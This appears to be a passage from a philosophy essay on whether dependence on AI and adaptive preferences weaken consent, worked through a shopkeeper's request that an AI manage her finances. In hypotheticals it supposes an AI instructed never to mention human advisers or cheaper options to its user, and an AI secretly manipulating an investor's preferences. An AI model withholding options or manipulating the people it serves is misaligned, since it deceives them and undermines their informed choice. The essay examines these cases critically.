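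On this account, losing a skill can make a choice non-voluntary even when the person's wants are stable and her reasoning is good. Suppose Ines's shop barely breaks even and she cannot afford an accountant. The company behind the AI then withdraws the version that waits for her approval, so she must either grant the AI standing authority or do the books herself. Three years ago she could have done them well, but now she would do them so badly that she would lose the shop and soon her home. She still wants what she wanted then, and, as in the earlier arithmetic, the lost skill alone has reversed her ranking. She picks the better option, but she does so because the alternative is ruin, so Olsaretti would say her choice is not voluntary.

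Colburn might disagree. He thinks a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because it will eventually kill him still chooses voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. One more month of bad accounts probably wouldn't close the shop either. But if that makes Ines's choice voluntary, a slow decline could hardly ever force anyone to do anything, even someone who can see where it leads.

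The original Ines has better options. She can go on approving the monthly summaries, which may be pointless but does not threaten her home. She can also pay an accountant, or take a course while the AI keeps working, and learning to question a summary should take less time than learning to produce one. Since these alternatives are acceptable, Olsaretti's account gives no reason to call her choice forced. Her dependence may force her to have some help with the accounts, but not to give up the power to review or dismiss that help.

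But Ines's options depend partly on other people. If cheap AI drove most bookkeepers out of business, another shopkeeper with the same skills and wants might have no acceptable alternative. The exact minimum for an acceptable option is also unclear. An accountant who cost a tenth of the shop's profit would be acceptable, and one who cost all of it would not be. Somewhere in between, the result of Olsaretti's test has to change from yes to no, whereas Feinberg can say that a choice becomes gradually less voluntary.

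Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes about her options. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she doesn't know that his gun is empty. She could safely have refused, but she acted because she thought she couldn't, so her action was non-voluntary. Olsaretti accepted this point in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Ines would be in a similar position if she wrongly believed that no accountant would take on such a small business, and that she would therefore lose her shop without the AI. Calling a few accountants might correct that belief and be enough to make her choice voluntary.

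*Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent*, by Henden, applies Olsaretti's account to heroin addiction. Researchers sometimes invite people addicted to heroin to join trials that supply it free. Discussions of their consent usually focus on whether they can resist the drug. Henden argues that some may be able to without knowing it. If such a person finds life on the street intolerable and thinks she can't stop using heroin, she may join because she sees no other way out. Researchers therefore can't presume that her consent is voluntary. Similarly, people who have relied on AI for years may underestimate how much they could relearn, and agree to arrangements they wrongly think they need.

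Henden was replying to Uusitalo and Broers, who consider this account of voluntariness too demanding. They describe a woman with cancer who will die in a month unless she joins a treatment trial that will postpone her death by a couple of months. They think Henden would have to call her consent non-voluntary. He answers that dying sooner may be acceptable to her, depending on her circumstances, motives and beliefs. This avoids that result but makes the minimum less objective. If acceptability depends that much on how each person sees her own situation, it is harder to say that Ines is wrong about hers.

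### If Ines would choose the AI anyway

Ines might have a failing shop and no accountant, but like the AI so much that she would grant it standing authority even if a good, cheap accountant lived next door. Olsaretti would then count her choice as voluntary, like Wendy's decision to stay in her city. Colburn says the same about mixed motives, since if Ines has another sufficient reason for her choice, she is not choosing only because the alternatives are unacceptable. He admits it may be very difficult to know whether this is true of a particular person. One way to find out is to offer that person an acceptable alternative and see whether they take it.

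Olsaretti's account differs from the restoration test. The original Ines would drop the AI if she got her old skill back, but on Olsaretti's account her choice is still voluntary because she can already get acceptable help elsewhere.

It also matters why Ines likes the AI. If she came to like it because she had no other options, that lack of options, which would otherwise have made her choice non-voluntary, has made it voluntary by changing what she wants. Wendy, too, may be content only because she has always known about the fence. This seems to be the most serious weakness of Olsaretti's account as a test for dependence. Colburn partly avoids it by requiring a fully autonomous choice to be voluntary and to have an explanation that does not need to stay hidden from the chooser. Ines's choice would fail this second requirement if she would stop liking the AI once she knew why she liked it,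 but not if she had knowingly resigned herself to it.

### What follows from having no choice

Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that on Olsaretti's account a person can be forced without anyone forcing her. A man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who takes a bad job to avoid severe hardship both count as choosing non-voluntarily. In some cases, it certainly matters whether a person or circumstances removed the alternatives. A patient with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because he would otherwise die, and no surgeon would refuse to operate on the grounds that he had no acceptable alternative. If the surgeon had poisoned him in order to sell him the operation, his agreement would look very different.

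Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, describes what would happen if contracts were binding only when both sides entered them voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense. Courts could not enforce contracts that very poor people entered for lack of an acceptable alternative. This would make it harder for the poor to borrow money or start a business, and so to escape poverty. An AI that acted only on voluntary requests would create a similar problem. It would have to refuse the man whose severe difficulty with numbers means he can't run his shop without it, even though he needs it more than Ines does.

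Olsaretti developed her account for a different purpose, to determine when people must bear the bad consequences of their choices. Used this way, it gives a more sensible answer about the failing shop. The AI may do what Ines asks, but if the arrangement goes badly, her agreement does not make her entirely responsible for the losses. Colburn similarly argues that even if decisions to die are non-voluntary, it does not follow that the state should prohibit them, because a prohibition would take away still more of the person's control over her life. He would rather give people better alternatives.

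Olsaretti and Colburn also disagree about options that are immoral but not harmful to the chooser. If the only accountant Ines can afford would hide her income from the tax office, with no risk of being caught, Colburn's view is that she still has an acceptable alternative to the AI. If she refuses it and chooses the AI, she does so voluntarily and deserves credit for her honesty. Olsaretti replies that the moral character of a person's options can affect whether they are acceptable.

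### Selling oneself and signing over the accounts

Mill objected to slavery contracts because they end all later freedom, and he added that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free". Feinberg thinks this argument would justify too much. He cites Arneson's point that cigarettes and fried food also shorten people's lives, and so reduce their total freedom. If protecting a person's future freedom justified overriding her choices, the state could ban those too.

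Feinberg holds that a sovereign person may give up her sovereignty, just as a country may. If Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and other countries stopped it with threats, Canada could complain that they had violated its independence. He also imagines someone who sells himself into slavery for ten million dollars so that he can give the money to medical research. The choice is extraordinary, but the man need not be mad, desperate or misinformed to make it.

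Still, Feinberg thinks the state may have good reason not to enforce any slavery contract. A choice this complete and permanent has to meet the highest standard of voluntariness, and there may be no reliable way to check whether a particular person's choice does. The buyer could pay for tests, but if they were unreliable, some mentally ill people would become slaves. Feinberg suggests it may be better to turn away a hundred people who really choose slavery than to enslave one who doesn't. The state could then presume every such contract is involuntary, although some might not be. A person could still obey a master for life, but he could leave whenever he changed his mind.

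Ines is asking to give up much less. She would hand over her accounts and investments but still run the shop and decide everything else in her life. She could probably cancel the arrangement, because competent adults can usually revoke the authority they give others to act for them. In that respect, her legal position would be like that of someone who agrees to be a slave under a contract no court will enforce.

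In practice, this right might not help her much. Without summaries, she might not notice that anything was wrong until the money was gone. She would also have to find someone to take over three or more years of records she can't read, and wait months for the change. Her arrangement would therefore be harder to undo than its legal terms suggest, and under Feinberg's rule it should meet a higher standard than one she could easily monitor and leave.

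But her choice is much easier to check than a slave's. She could try giving the AI standing authority for three months, with an accountant reviewing the results, and then say whether she still wanted the arrangement. Feinberg's case for refusing all slavery contracts therefore gives little support to refusing all standing authority for an AI. It would give more support to refusing if someone wanted to hand over her money, medical decisions and correspondence permanently, with nobody else able to inspect what the AI did.

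Ines might also change her mind later. Feinberg discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks for her consent. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, because he deliberately gave up the right to release her from it, though she might be justified in breaking it out of pity. Ines accepts that leaving would be expensive, but she hasn't told the AI to ignore her if she wants to leave, so Feinberg's argument for holding the Russian to his earlier decision doesn't apply to her.

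### Six versions of the request

Ines could make the same request for several reasons. Her reason makes little difference on Nussbaum's theory, because Nussbaum is concerned with the capabilities that standing authority would take away from Ines. On the other accounts, the verdict depends on her reason. In each version below, Ines knows she has an acceptable alternative, unless the description says otherwise.

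| Version of Ines | Elster: is her preference adaptive? | Feinberg: is her choice voluntary enough? | Olsaretti: is her choice voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lost the skill but can afford an accountant | No | Yes, if she has really taken in the risk to her savings | Yes |
| She lost the skill and has no other way to keep the shop and her home | No | Unclear, because her dependence may count as pressure or as background | No |
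| She wrongly believes that she would lose her shop without the AI | No | Not until someone corrects her | No |
| She wrongly believes that she can cancel with a click | No | Not until someone corrects her | Yes |
| She stopped caring about being in charge because she lost the skill | Yes, if she didn't deliberately change her wants | Yes | Yes |
| She learned that the AI does the work better than she ever did | No | Yes | Yes |

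The Ines who thinks she can cancel with a click is mistaken about the arrangement she is choosing, not about her alternatives, so Olsaretti's definition does not count her choice as non-voluntary. It gives the same result for the man who put arsenic on his eggs, since he could have eaten them plain. A lack of acceptable alternatives therefore can't be the only thing that makes a choice non-voluntary.

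The Ines who stopped caring about being in charge chooses voluntarily on both accounts. She has made no mistake, nobody is pressuring her, and she could hire an accountant tomorrow. If anything still weakens her consent, it must be how she came to want what she is asking for.

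## How the origin of a preference can weaken consent

If Ines has stopped caring who runs her finances, she can give calm, informed and unforced consent to standing authority over them. Enoch thinks such consent can still be weak if she has this preference because someone wronged her.

Enoch starts from a passage in *On Liberty* about Mormon polygamy. Mill condemned the practice but thought the state should not end it by force, because the women had entered their marriages voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treated their consent as settling the question and did not ask how they had come to want such marriages. He allows that Mill may have meant something subtler, for example that becoming one of several wives was the best life open to many of these women. Consent can turn a theft into a gift, and Enoch argues that it has this power because autonomy is valuable and people need to be able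 to give and withhold permission to shape their own lives. If a choice does little to express the chooser's autonomy, consent based on it may therefore permit less than consent usually does.

### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". One, sovereignty, is having the final word on a matter. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't give him the salt at dinner. If he tells her he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway, and she still refuses, she violates his sovereignty, even though salt has nothing to do with anything he deeply values.

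Non-alienation is living according to one's own deep commitments. Suppose two patients refuse a blood transfusion that would save their lives. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses out of religious conviction. The other is terrified of needles and does not identify with his fear. A doctor who gave the transfusions anyway would override both patients' decisions, but would violate a deep commitment only in the first case. If both patients lost consciousness before treatment, little objection would remain to treating the man who fears needles, but treating the Christian Scientist would still be troubling because she refused for reasons central to who she is.

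Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is non-alienation, but never when it is sovereignty. If a man asks for the salt, the fact that he would have decided differently under other conditions is no reason to withhold it. This limits what the restoration test can show. If Ines would refuse to grant standing authority once she had her old skill back, her request may conflict with her deeper commitments. But the decision belongs to Ines as she is now, and she has agreed.

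Ines keeps sovereignty over her accounts even if her preference is adaptive, because she has the final word on them whatever shaped that preference. Dismissing her request because of its history might even take that final word from her. So if the history weakens her consent, it must be because the preference is in some sense not her own.

### What would make a preference not her own

In one influential answer, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for harmony between a person's desires and her desires about those desires. The patient who is afraid of needles lacks this harmony, since he is moved by a fear he does not endorse. But a woman in a deeply patriarchal society may have it when she goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, wants to want it, and has no wish to rebel. If harmony were enough for autonomy, she would be fully autonomous,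 and a neighbour who did the same with secret resentment would be less so. Enoch thinks the woman's complete approval may only show how deep the oppression goes. His objection applies to any test based only on the person's own attitudes, including Bruckner's test of whether she would endorse the preference on reflection.

Going hungry for no good reason is plainly bad for her, but that doesn't seem to be what undermines her autonomy. Enoch imagines another woman who makes the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of women, and he sees no failure of autonomy there. The content of a preference can also be fine when its origin is not. If an AI secretly manipulated a reckless investor into wanting safer funds, his preferences would be better but still not fully his.

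That leaves the preference's history. Some philosophers have tried to describe the wrong kind of history without making moral judgements, for example by listing causes such as coercion and manipulation, or by asking whether the person would accept the history on reflection. Enoch replies that nobody need have coerced or manipulated the hungry woman, and that she might well accept her history. He also doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without moral terms. That doubt seems right for manipulation by an AI. An AI that tells Ines how well it has done influences her, but to decide whether it is manipulating her, we would probably have to say how it ought to treat her.

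### The robbed fox

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it in the right way. By injustice he means a violation of her rights or of what she is entitled to. The fox in Aesop's fable may be irrational to stop wanting the grapes, but nobody wronged him, so his new preference is no less his own. In Enoch's version, the fox is entitled to the grapes and can easily reach them until Aesop takes them away. If he stops wanting them as a result, his new preference lacks autonomy, even though the two foxes may have exactly the same thoughts about grapes.

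Enoch explains why a theft should matter more than a high trellis by appealing to the idea of being the author of one's own life. Someone who acts on preferences that her oppressors caused seems more like their pawn. He admits he has no analysis of authorship to support this. Bad luck can also shape what people want without their having any say. Enoch says he is following Terlazzo, who had already combined history with moral judgement in 2016. Terlazzo pays more attention to how good a person's options were when she formed the preference. Suppose all the bookkeepers in Ines's town retire, through nobody's fault, and she stops caring about her accounts because she has no decent way to look after them. Her poor options would be a reason for doubt on Terlazzo's approach but not on Enoch's criterion, although he says injustice is only one of several things that can make a preference less autonomous.

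A preference can be a person's own even if an injustice helped cause it. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and locks him for years in a room containing little but a piano. He comes to love playing and still plays after his release. He would not have this preference without the kidnapping, yet it seems to be his own, because the injustice of his confinement is incidental to what he discovered about the piano. Enoch concedes that he cannot say exactly which causal connections between an injustice and a preference matter. Ines could have a preference like this if her bank had illegally forced customers to take an AI with their accounts, and she had studied its work and found it excellent. The bank would have wronged her, but her liking for the AI would still be her own.

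The loss of autonomy also comes in degrees, and is greater when the injustice is more serious and when it explains more of the preference. Suppose a company lies to two shopkeepers about its AI. The first would never have signed up if she had known the truth, while the second hated bookkeeping so much that she would have signed up anyway and formed the same preference. The lie contributed in both cases, but Enoch thinks a preference may still be autonomous if something other than injustice would have been enough to produce it. The lie could therefore weaken the first shopkeeper's consent without weakening the second's.

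Ines, as described so far, resembles the original fox, since the AI did honest and useful work and nobody hid anything from her.

### When a product's design wrongs its user

Suppose instead that the company behind the AI had found in tests that most customers who only approved summaries could no longer judge them after a year. The company hid this and advertised the monthly approval as a way to stay in control. Ines believed the advertisement, lost the skill and eventually stopped caring who was in charge. Her case now resembles that of the robbed fox. In a similar case from Enoch, someone lies to a young musician about her prospects and she comes to prefer philosophy. If she then lets you take her instruments, he thinks her permission may not have its full force.

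Cases where a company lies to its customers are easy to judge. A product can also make people dependent without wronging them, by being so good that they stop doing the work themselves. A taxi company does not wrong passengers who forget how to drive, and it need not warn them, because everyone can see that riding in a taxi is not driving practice. A company's silence is harder to excuse when it has measured a loss of skill that its customers would struggle to notice, especially if it promotes their approval as a safeguard.

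A company also wrongs its users when it withholds what is already theirs. Ines is entitled to her own financial records. If the company stored them in a format that only its software could read, and refused to convert them when she asked, it would be taking away her option to leave.

Other designs are less clear. For example, the company might remove the AI's plain-language explanations of each summary, even though they cost nothing extra to provide, after noticing that customers who read them are more likely to cancel. Companies do not generally owe customers every feature they could provide. But if the company sold Ines an adviser that is supposed to act in her interests, it breaks that promise by keeping her ignorant so that she will stay. Colburn's idea of covert influence is useful here, because the company could hardly expect its plan to keep working if it told Ines why it removed the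 explanations.

The company might also nudge her, steering her choice without removing any options, such as by ticking the box for standing authority in advance and letting customers untick it. According to Enoch's *How nudging upsets autonomy*, a nudge need not offend against sovereignty or non-alienation, but it breaks the connection between them. Ines could have unticked the box, so she had the final word, and the arrangement might suit her values perfectly. But it would suit them because the company guessed well, not because she used her final word to make it so. This is a milder complaint than deception, and it would put her in the robbed fox's position only if the company owed her a neutral form.

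Deciding whether a real product belongs with these examples requires evidence about its makers as well as its users. The Replika users who said they could not go for a walk without their companion app were plainly dependent, but people can become dependent on a product that nobody designed to have that effect. The experiments on lost skill described earlier have the same limit, because they measured effects on users and did not examine how companies chose their designs. Stronger evidence would be that a company compared two versions and then released the one users found harder to leave, or that it knew more about lost skills than it told customers.

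### Two objections from Pettigrew

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees with Enoch that the history of a preference matters more than its content. He cites Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, a woman so unselfish that she has no wishes of her own. If a man in a fairly equal society had reached the same preferences through reflection, people might find them strange but would probably not doubt that they were his. But Pettigrew denies that an unjust history always makes a preference less autonomous.

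His main counterexample is a gay man in a violently homophobic society who takes pride in solving his problems alone. He cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation without help, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia alone. Oppression caused this preference, and he formed it because acting alone was not an option, but it is hard to believe it isn't his own.

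Pettigrew also imagines a society that credits men with innate moral wisdom and so never corrects boys, but criticises girls when they are selfish or cruel. The girls grow up with better values than the boys. The society treats women unjustly by regarding them as less autonomous than men, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's good values lack autonomy.

Enoch could not easily answer that the activist is like the kidnapped pianist, because the activist joined the group to fight oppression, so oppression is not incidental to his story. A better reply uses Enoch's own exception, that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps once they understand what was wrong with how they came by it. The activist understands the oppression very well. But the endorsement must not be a product of the same injustice, or the hungry woman would qualify too. Enoch says he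 has only sketched how this exception works. If it has to cover cases as ordinary as the activist's, much of the criterion's usefulness depends on details he has not worked out.

Pettigrew's other objection is that the criterion may be circular. A society is unjust partly because it leaves people's preferences unsatisfied, or satisfies only preferences that it has distorted. But on Enoch's criterion, a preference counts as distorted only if the society that shaped it is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a society that gives women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Both sexes come to want, in moderation, what their roles provide, and both get it. To know whether the society is oppressive, we need to know whether it has distorted their preferences, which in turn depends on whether it is oppressive. He fears that there may be no fact of the matter.

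A company could create a small version of this society if its AI gradually led people to want less say in their own affairs and then gave them only as much as they wanted. If they are all satisfied, has the company wronged them? Arguing that it has because their wants are distorted would be circular, since on Enoch's criterion their wants are distorted only if the company wronged them.

We can avoid the circularity when we can identify the wrong without looking at the wants it produced. Lying to Ines about lost skills is wrong whether or not she ends up content, and so is withholding her records. Enoch relies on a similar idea when he says that an earlier violation of autonomy can be the injustice that makes a later preference less autonomous. His criterion is therefore most useful where a company has deceived its users or taken something that belongs to them. It is much less useful for judging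 a product that its makers openly design to be hard to give up and that its users are glad to have.

### How the pressure works

In September 2026, Pettigrew proposed that what matters is how unjust pressure produces a preference. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he describes a visitor who admires an ornament and whose host offers it as a gift. Normally the visitor may take it. But suppose the host's family used to punish her whenever she wanted anything for herself, and she became sincerely unselfish because someone who only pretends may slip up and be caught. Pettigrew thinks it would then be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had not offered it.

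In another example, a patient agrees to an operation that may cure or kill her. Without it, she will become too ill to work. She has grown up in a society where films, schools and parents all teach that only a productive life has value. Nobody has threatened her, but she has never had access to another way of thinking, and Pettigrew doubts that her consent is fully effective.

Pettigrew contrasts the host and the patient with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people in many ways. While raising the child, Holt comes to see games that once looked dull and repetitive as part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though injustice led to the first. Holt's preferences changed through close attention to what raising a child is like.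 The host had little room to decide what to want, and the patient may have had room but lacked the resources to use it. Even under pressure, Holt had more room and more resources than they did. In a journal article of the same title, Pettigrew (2026) sorts a range of such mechanisms by whether they can lead to effective consent.

This account fits the earlier examples well. The activist came to value collective work by taking part in it. The pianist had years to learn what playing the piano was like, which may explain better than Enoch does why the kidnapping seems incidental.

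The account's implications for companion apps are less clear. Someone who talks to one for hours a day pays it a lot of attention. But a company could build an app that adjusts its behaviour according to which responses keep the user from leaving, which a child does not do with a parent. Close attention is a good way to learn what something is like only if the thing does not change to suit the observer, so the user of such an app may be attending mostly to what the company has learned about her.

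### Three people who use AI

Marta, Piotr and Leila each want an AI to take over managing their own savings. Marta and Piotr work for a firm that requires them to use AI for its invoices. Employers may usually choose which tools their staff use, so the requirement itself is not unjust. But the firm also threatens to dismiss anyone who reports the AI's mistakes.

Marta quietly checks the AI's work against her own for a year. She learns where it is better than she is and where it goes wrong, and then decides that she would like a similar AI to manage her savings. Like Holt, she formed her preference by paying attention, so the firm's threat does little to weaken her consent. (Her evidence is about invoices, though. She has not yet looked closely at how an AI invests.)

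Piotr doesn't check anything. He finds that the safest way to avoid voicing criticism is to have none, and he becomes a sincere enthusiast. When he asks an AI to run his savings, nobody at work will know or care, but he is still acting on a preference he formed to avoid punishment. His consent resembles the gift of the ornament.

Leila has asked the same AI all her questions about money since she was a student. The company has instructed it never to mention human advisers or simple funds that she could manage herself. She has come to think that sensible adults hand everything over. Like the patient, she lacks what she would need to form a different view, and the company is responsible for that. If the company had given no such instruction and she had never asked anyone else, she would be equally ignorant, but nobody would have wronged her.

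Ines has been in two of these positions. In her first year with the AI she could still check its work, so the trust she formed then had a good basis, like Marta's. Now she cannot examine what it does, so she cannot find out by paying attention whether it still deserves that trust. Nobody wronged her, so her consent is not weak by Enoch's criterion. Pettigrew deliberately leaves open whether the pressure has to be unjust, but his explanation is about the room and resources people have to make up their own minds, and Ines is short of one such resource. It is hard to see why this shortage should weaken her consent if a company caused it by lying, but not if it developed over three years without any deception. The cause may matter more to who is entitled to rely on her consent than to how strong that consent is.

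### Whether the company may rely on her consent

Return to the company that hid its findings about lost skills. Ines asks for standing authority, which would earn the company a higher fee. Enoch thinks that her consent is equally defective whoever wronged her. If she took her request to a rival company, the rival would get no better permission, but it might not know about the deception and so might not be to blame for acting on her request. The first company has no such excuse. It would also be profiting from its own wrong, which is a reason for suspicion even if her preference is entirely her own. (The legal doctrine of undue influence reflects a similar suspicion of people who benefit from their hold over someone else.)

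What the company may do also depends on how its deception affected Ines. It may have taken away her skill without changing what she values. She would still rather run her own finances well, but she no longer can, and standing authority is the best arrangement left. Enoch thinks that others have as much reason as ever not to interfere with such a choice, and that taking away someone's best remaining option would add insult to injury. But choosing that option does not mean that she agrees to the loss of the others. If someone had robbed the young musician of her chance to compose, her decision to study philosophy rather than law would not make the robbery any less wrong. The company may act on Ines's request, but it cannot treat the request as forgiveness, and she could still fairly demand that it pay for her to retrain.

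If the deception also led her to stop caring about being in charge, her consent is weaker, even though she has fewer complaints. A customer who resents what the company did gives it better permission than one who is happy. This may seem odd, but if contentment repaired the consent, a company could get better permission by changing its customers' wants more thoroughly.

Weak consent is not in itself a reason to refuse. Enoch compares the situation to helping a friend with a somewhat foolish project. You have a reason to help because it is his project and his life, but that reason is weaker if an injustice to him produced the wish. Other reasons may remain. Ines needs someone to do her accounts next month, and the company would make things worse if it abandoned her out of regret. Likewise, a surgeon who has poisoned his patient must still operate. Her need is a reason to continue the present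 work, but a much weaker reason to begin an arrangement that would be harder to leave and more profitable for the company.

The company could improve her consent by telling her what it had hidden and how this might have affected what she wants. It could also give her her records in a usable form and pay an independent accountant to teach her to read the summaries. If she then understood what had happened and still wanted standing authority, she might have made the preference her own in Enoch's sense. Some doubt would remain, because the deception had helped to form the values she would use to judge it. The accountant would be better placed than the company to ask whether she still wanted the arrangement, because he would earn nothing if she said yes.

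## Whether doubting these preferences is hard paternalism in disguise

Suppose the accountant asks Ines whether she still wants the arrangement, and she says yes. She has stopped caring who runs her finances and she knows why. Nobody has deceived her, and she could afford other help. He refuses to set up the standing authority anyway, on the grounds that her preference is adaptive. Ines might reply that he simply thinks people ought to run their own affairs, and has found a polite way to overrule her. Her complaint amounts to this argument:

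1. A soft paternalist may interfere with a person's choice for her own good only if the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out.
2. When critics call a preference adaptive, they treat a competent, informed and unforced choice as if it were not voluntary enough.
3. Critics call a preference adaptive only when they dislike what the person has chosen.
4. So the critics' view of what is good for her decides whether they count her choice as voluntary.
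5. Anyone who overrides a competent, informed and unforced choice because of his own view of the chooser's good is a hard paternalist.
6. So critics who override choices by calling them adaptive are hard paternalists, whatever they call themselves.

The conclusion applies only to critics who override a choice, not to someone who only asks Ines about her reasons. Step 4 also doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because a critic might look into her preference because he dislikes it but doubt it because of something in its history. Similarly, a teacher who checks for plagiarism only in the essays of pupils he distrusts may still find it.

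### Berlin, Pope and Arneson

The best-known version of the complaint is in the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He attacked political theories on which each person has a "real" self, wiser than the one that speaks, so that rulers can force people to do things and claim to be carrying out their wishes. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not. Berlin allowed that coercing a man for a good he is too blind to see may sometimes benefit him, but he rejected the further claim that the man has really willed it and so is not being coerced.

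By this standard, the restoration test is harmless as long as people describe its result correctly. Perhaps Ines would run her own finances if she had her skill back. But to conclude that she doesn't really want the AI to run them would be the impersonation Berlin had in mind, because the actual Ines has just asked it to.

Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, uses Berlin's phrase to criticize defenses of hard paternalism that claim the person has in some sense consented to the restriction. He finds such arguments "torn between incoherence and lacking moral force". Ines's case suggests why. If the accountant claimed that she consents to his refusal, he would contradict what she has told him. If he claimed only that she would consent under better conditions, he would avoid that contradiction, but it would be unclear why consent she never gave should permit anything. Pope thinks that very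 few of these arguments escape the dilemma, and that even those ultimately rely on beneficence, the aim of doing the person good. He wants policymakers to weigh openly whether the benefits of hard paternalism are large enough to justify restricting someone's liberty, though he does not conclude that they should give up such policies.

Pope's criticism doesn't apply directly to people who call a preference adaptive. They claim that Ines's consent to the arrangement is weak, which doesn't imply that she refused it.

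Arneson comes closer to the charge, because he discusses what counts as voluntary. He takes the essence of paternalism to be "overriding the individual's own evaluation of where her own good lies". Soft paternalists try to avoid this by interfering only with choices that are not voluntary enough, but people often choose quite voluntarily what is bad for them. If soft paternalists raised the standard until no bad choice counted as voluntary, they could forbid everything that hard paternalists can, and the difference between the two positions would be trivial.

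Arneson credits Feinberg with refusing to escape hard cases this way. Feinberg's "litmus test" for telling a liberal from a paternalist is the case of a person who understands her situation and chooses voluntarily, but whose basic desires strike many people as bad, perverse or distorted. The liberal has to let her choose. Critics of adaptive preferences usually think them distorted, so by Feinberg's test anyone who overrides this version of Ines is a paternalist.

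Arneson defends hard paternalism, Pope would permit it when the benefits are large enough, and Berlin granted that it can do good. All three object to hiding it. The accountant could instead tell Ines openly that her choice is her own, that he thinks it a bad one, and that the danger to her savings is serious enough to justify stopping her. He would then have to defend that last claim, which he now avoids doing by talking about how her preference arose.

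### Choosing whom to doubt

A critic can use even an accurate test for adaptation to promote his own view of the good if he chooses selectively whom to test. Suppose 100 shopkeepers ask an AI to take more control and another 100 ask it to take less, and in each group 30 have the preference only because they adapted. An adviser has a perfect test but uses it only on people who want to give up control. He correctly doubts 30 of them and nobody in the other group. If the test also flagged one in ten of those who had not adapted, seven more people would have to defend preferences that did not come from adaptation, and all seven would want to give up control. Most of the adviser's doubts are justified, but he directs them only at people who want to give up control because of his own opinion about control.

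Arneson uses a method that can help detect disguised hard paternalism. Feinberg looks for non-paternalistic reasons for a law requiring people to wear bright red clothing in the woods during hunting season. For example, some people would forget the danger, and hunters suffer when they shoot someone by accident. Arneson imagines a place where these reasons don't apply. Everyone knows the risk, those who take it enjoy it and carry insurance, and the hunters feel no regret. He still thinks the law is sensible, so for him the good of the people taking the risk is reason enough.

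One can question a critic of Ines in the same way. If he would also stop a shopkeeper who had kept her skill, had always hated bookkeeping and wanted the same arrangement, then Ines's history makes no difference to him. And if he wouldn't doubt a preference for keeping control that had the same kind of history as hers, then the history alone doesn't trouble him.

A critic who objects only when someone has adapted and also wants to give up control is harder to classify. He might say that he examines a preference's history only when a lot is at stake, as a doctor might order a test only if the illness would be serious. This is a fair answer if Ines's savings are at stake, since she also wants to keep them. But it fails if he means that she would no longer be in charge, because he and Ines disagree about whether that is a loss.

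### If almost everyone has adapted

Those who call this doubt disguised hard paternalism make four further points. The most general is that nearly all preferences adapt to circumstances. Begon accepts this in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, since what people want reflects the options they can expect to have and what they think they are able to do. Ines may love her town partly because she could never afford to leave it. Pettigrew notes that even the most privileged people face limited options and often come to value what is available. If every such preference lost its protection, there would be hardly any presumption against interfering with anyone.

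This objection defeats the broadest definition, on which a preference is adaptive whenever a person's options shaped it. But the accounts that matter here are narrower. Elster's concerns changes in preference that happen without the person's awareness, Nussbaum's concerns preferences for going without something important, and Enoch's concerns preferences shaped by a wrong done to the person.

Enoch's account could still cast doubt on a great many preferences, because on a demanding theory of justice, most people have suffered some injustice that affected what they want. Enoch replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so this would show only that many preferences are less than fully autonomous. He calls this a worry about politics, and perhaps the human condition, rather than about his theory. That seems defensible as a view about autonomy. But if there are grounds to doubt almost everyone,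 critics can't act on every doubt, and it would be natural for them to act on doubts about the preferences they dislike. They could reduce this risk by setting a threshold beforehand. For example, an adviser might decide to doubt a customer's request only if a company seriously deceived him and the deception explains most of what he wants, so a pre-ticked box on a form would not be enough.

### Wishes to keep control

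Bruno owns the shop next to Ines's and refuses to let an AI do his books. When he started thirty years ago, no software could have done them for him, and he couldn't afford an accountant. He hated the work, but over time he came to believe that anyone who doesn't do his own books isn't a proper shopkeeper. If he believes this only because he once had no choice, his preference is adaptive too, and a critic who doubts Ines's preference should also doubt his.

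The counterpart to the restoration test for Bruno is whether he would still want to do his own books if a good AI had been available from the start. He can check this more easily than Ines can check her own case, because the option he once lacked now exists. He could give the AI a copy of his records for a month while still doing the books himself. If his pride faded once he saw the result, that would suggest he had adapted. If it didn't, he might value the work for good reasons, or he might be keeping up a thirty-year habit whose original cause is gone.

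There is one good reason to look harder at Ines's request than at Bruno's refusal, which is that he can change his mind next month, while changing hers would be slow and expensive. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm it risks would be hard to undo, whether or not one thinks it good for people to be in charge. But this standard doesn't always favour keeping control. If Bruno invests his retirement savings badly for ten years, he can't get those years back, so his choice calls for a closer look too. A critic who worries about irreversible decisions only when someone wants to delegate is applying the standard with a bias towards control.

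### When agreement counts against her

Approval can itself be a product of oppression, as in Enoch's example of the hungry woman. Pettigrew describes how this could happen to a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. The man comes to prefer relationships with women, then may come to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on at each higher level. If critics reason about Ines like this, it is hard to see what she could say in her own defence, because they would take her approval as confirmation that she had adapted thoroughly.

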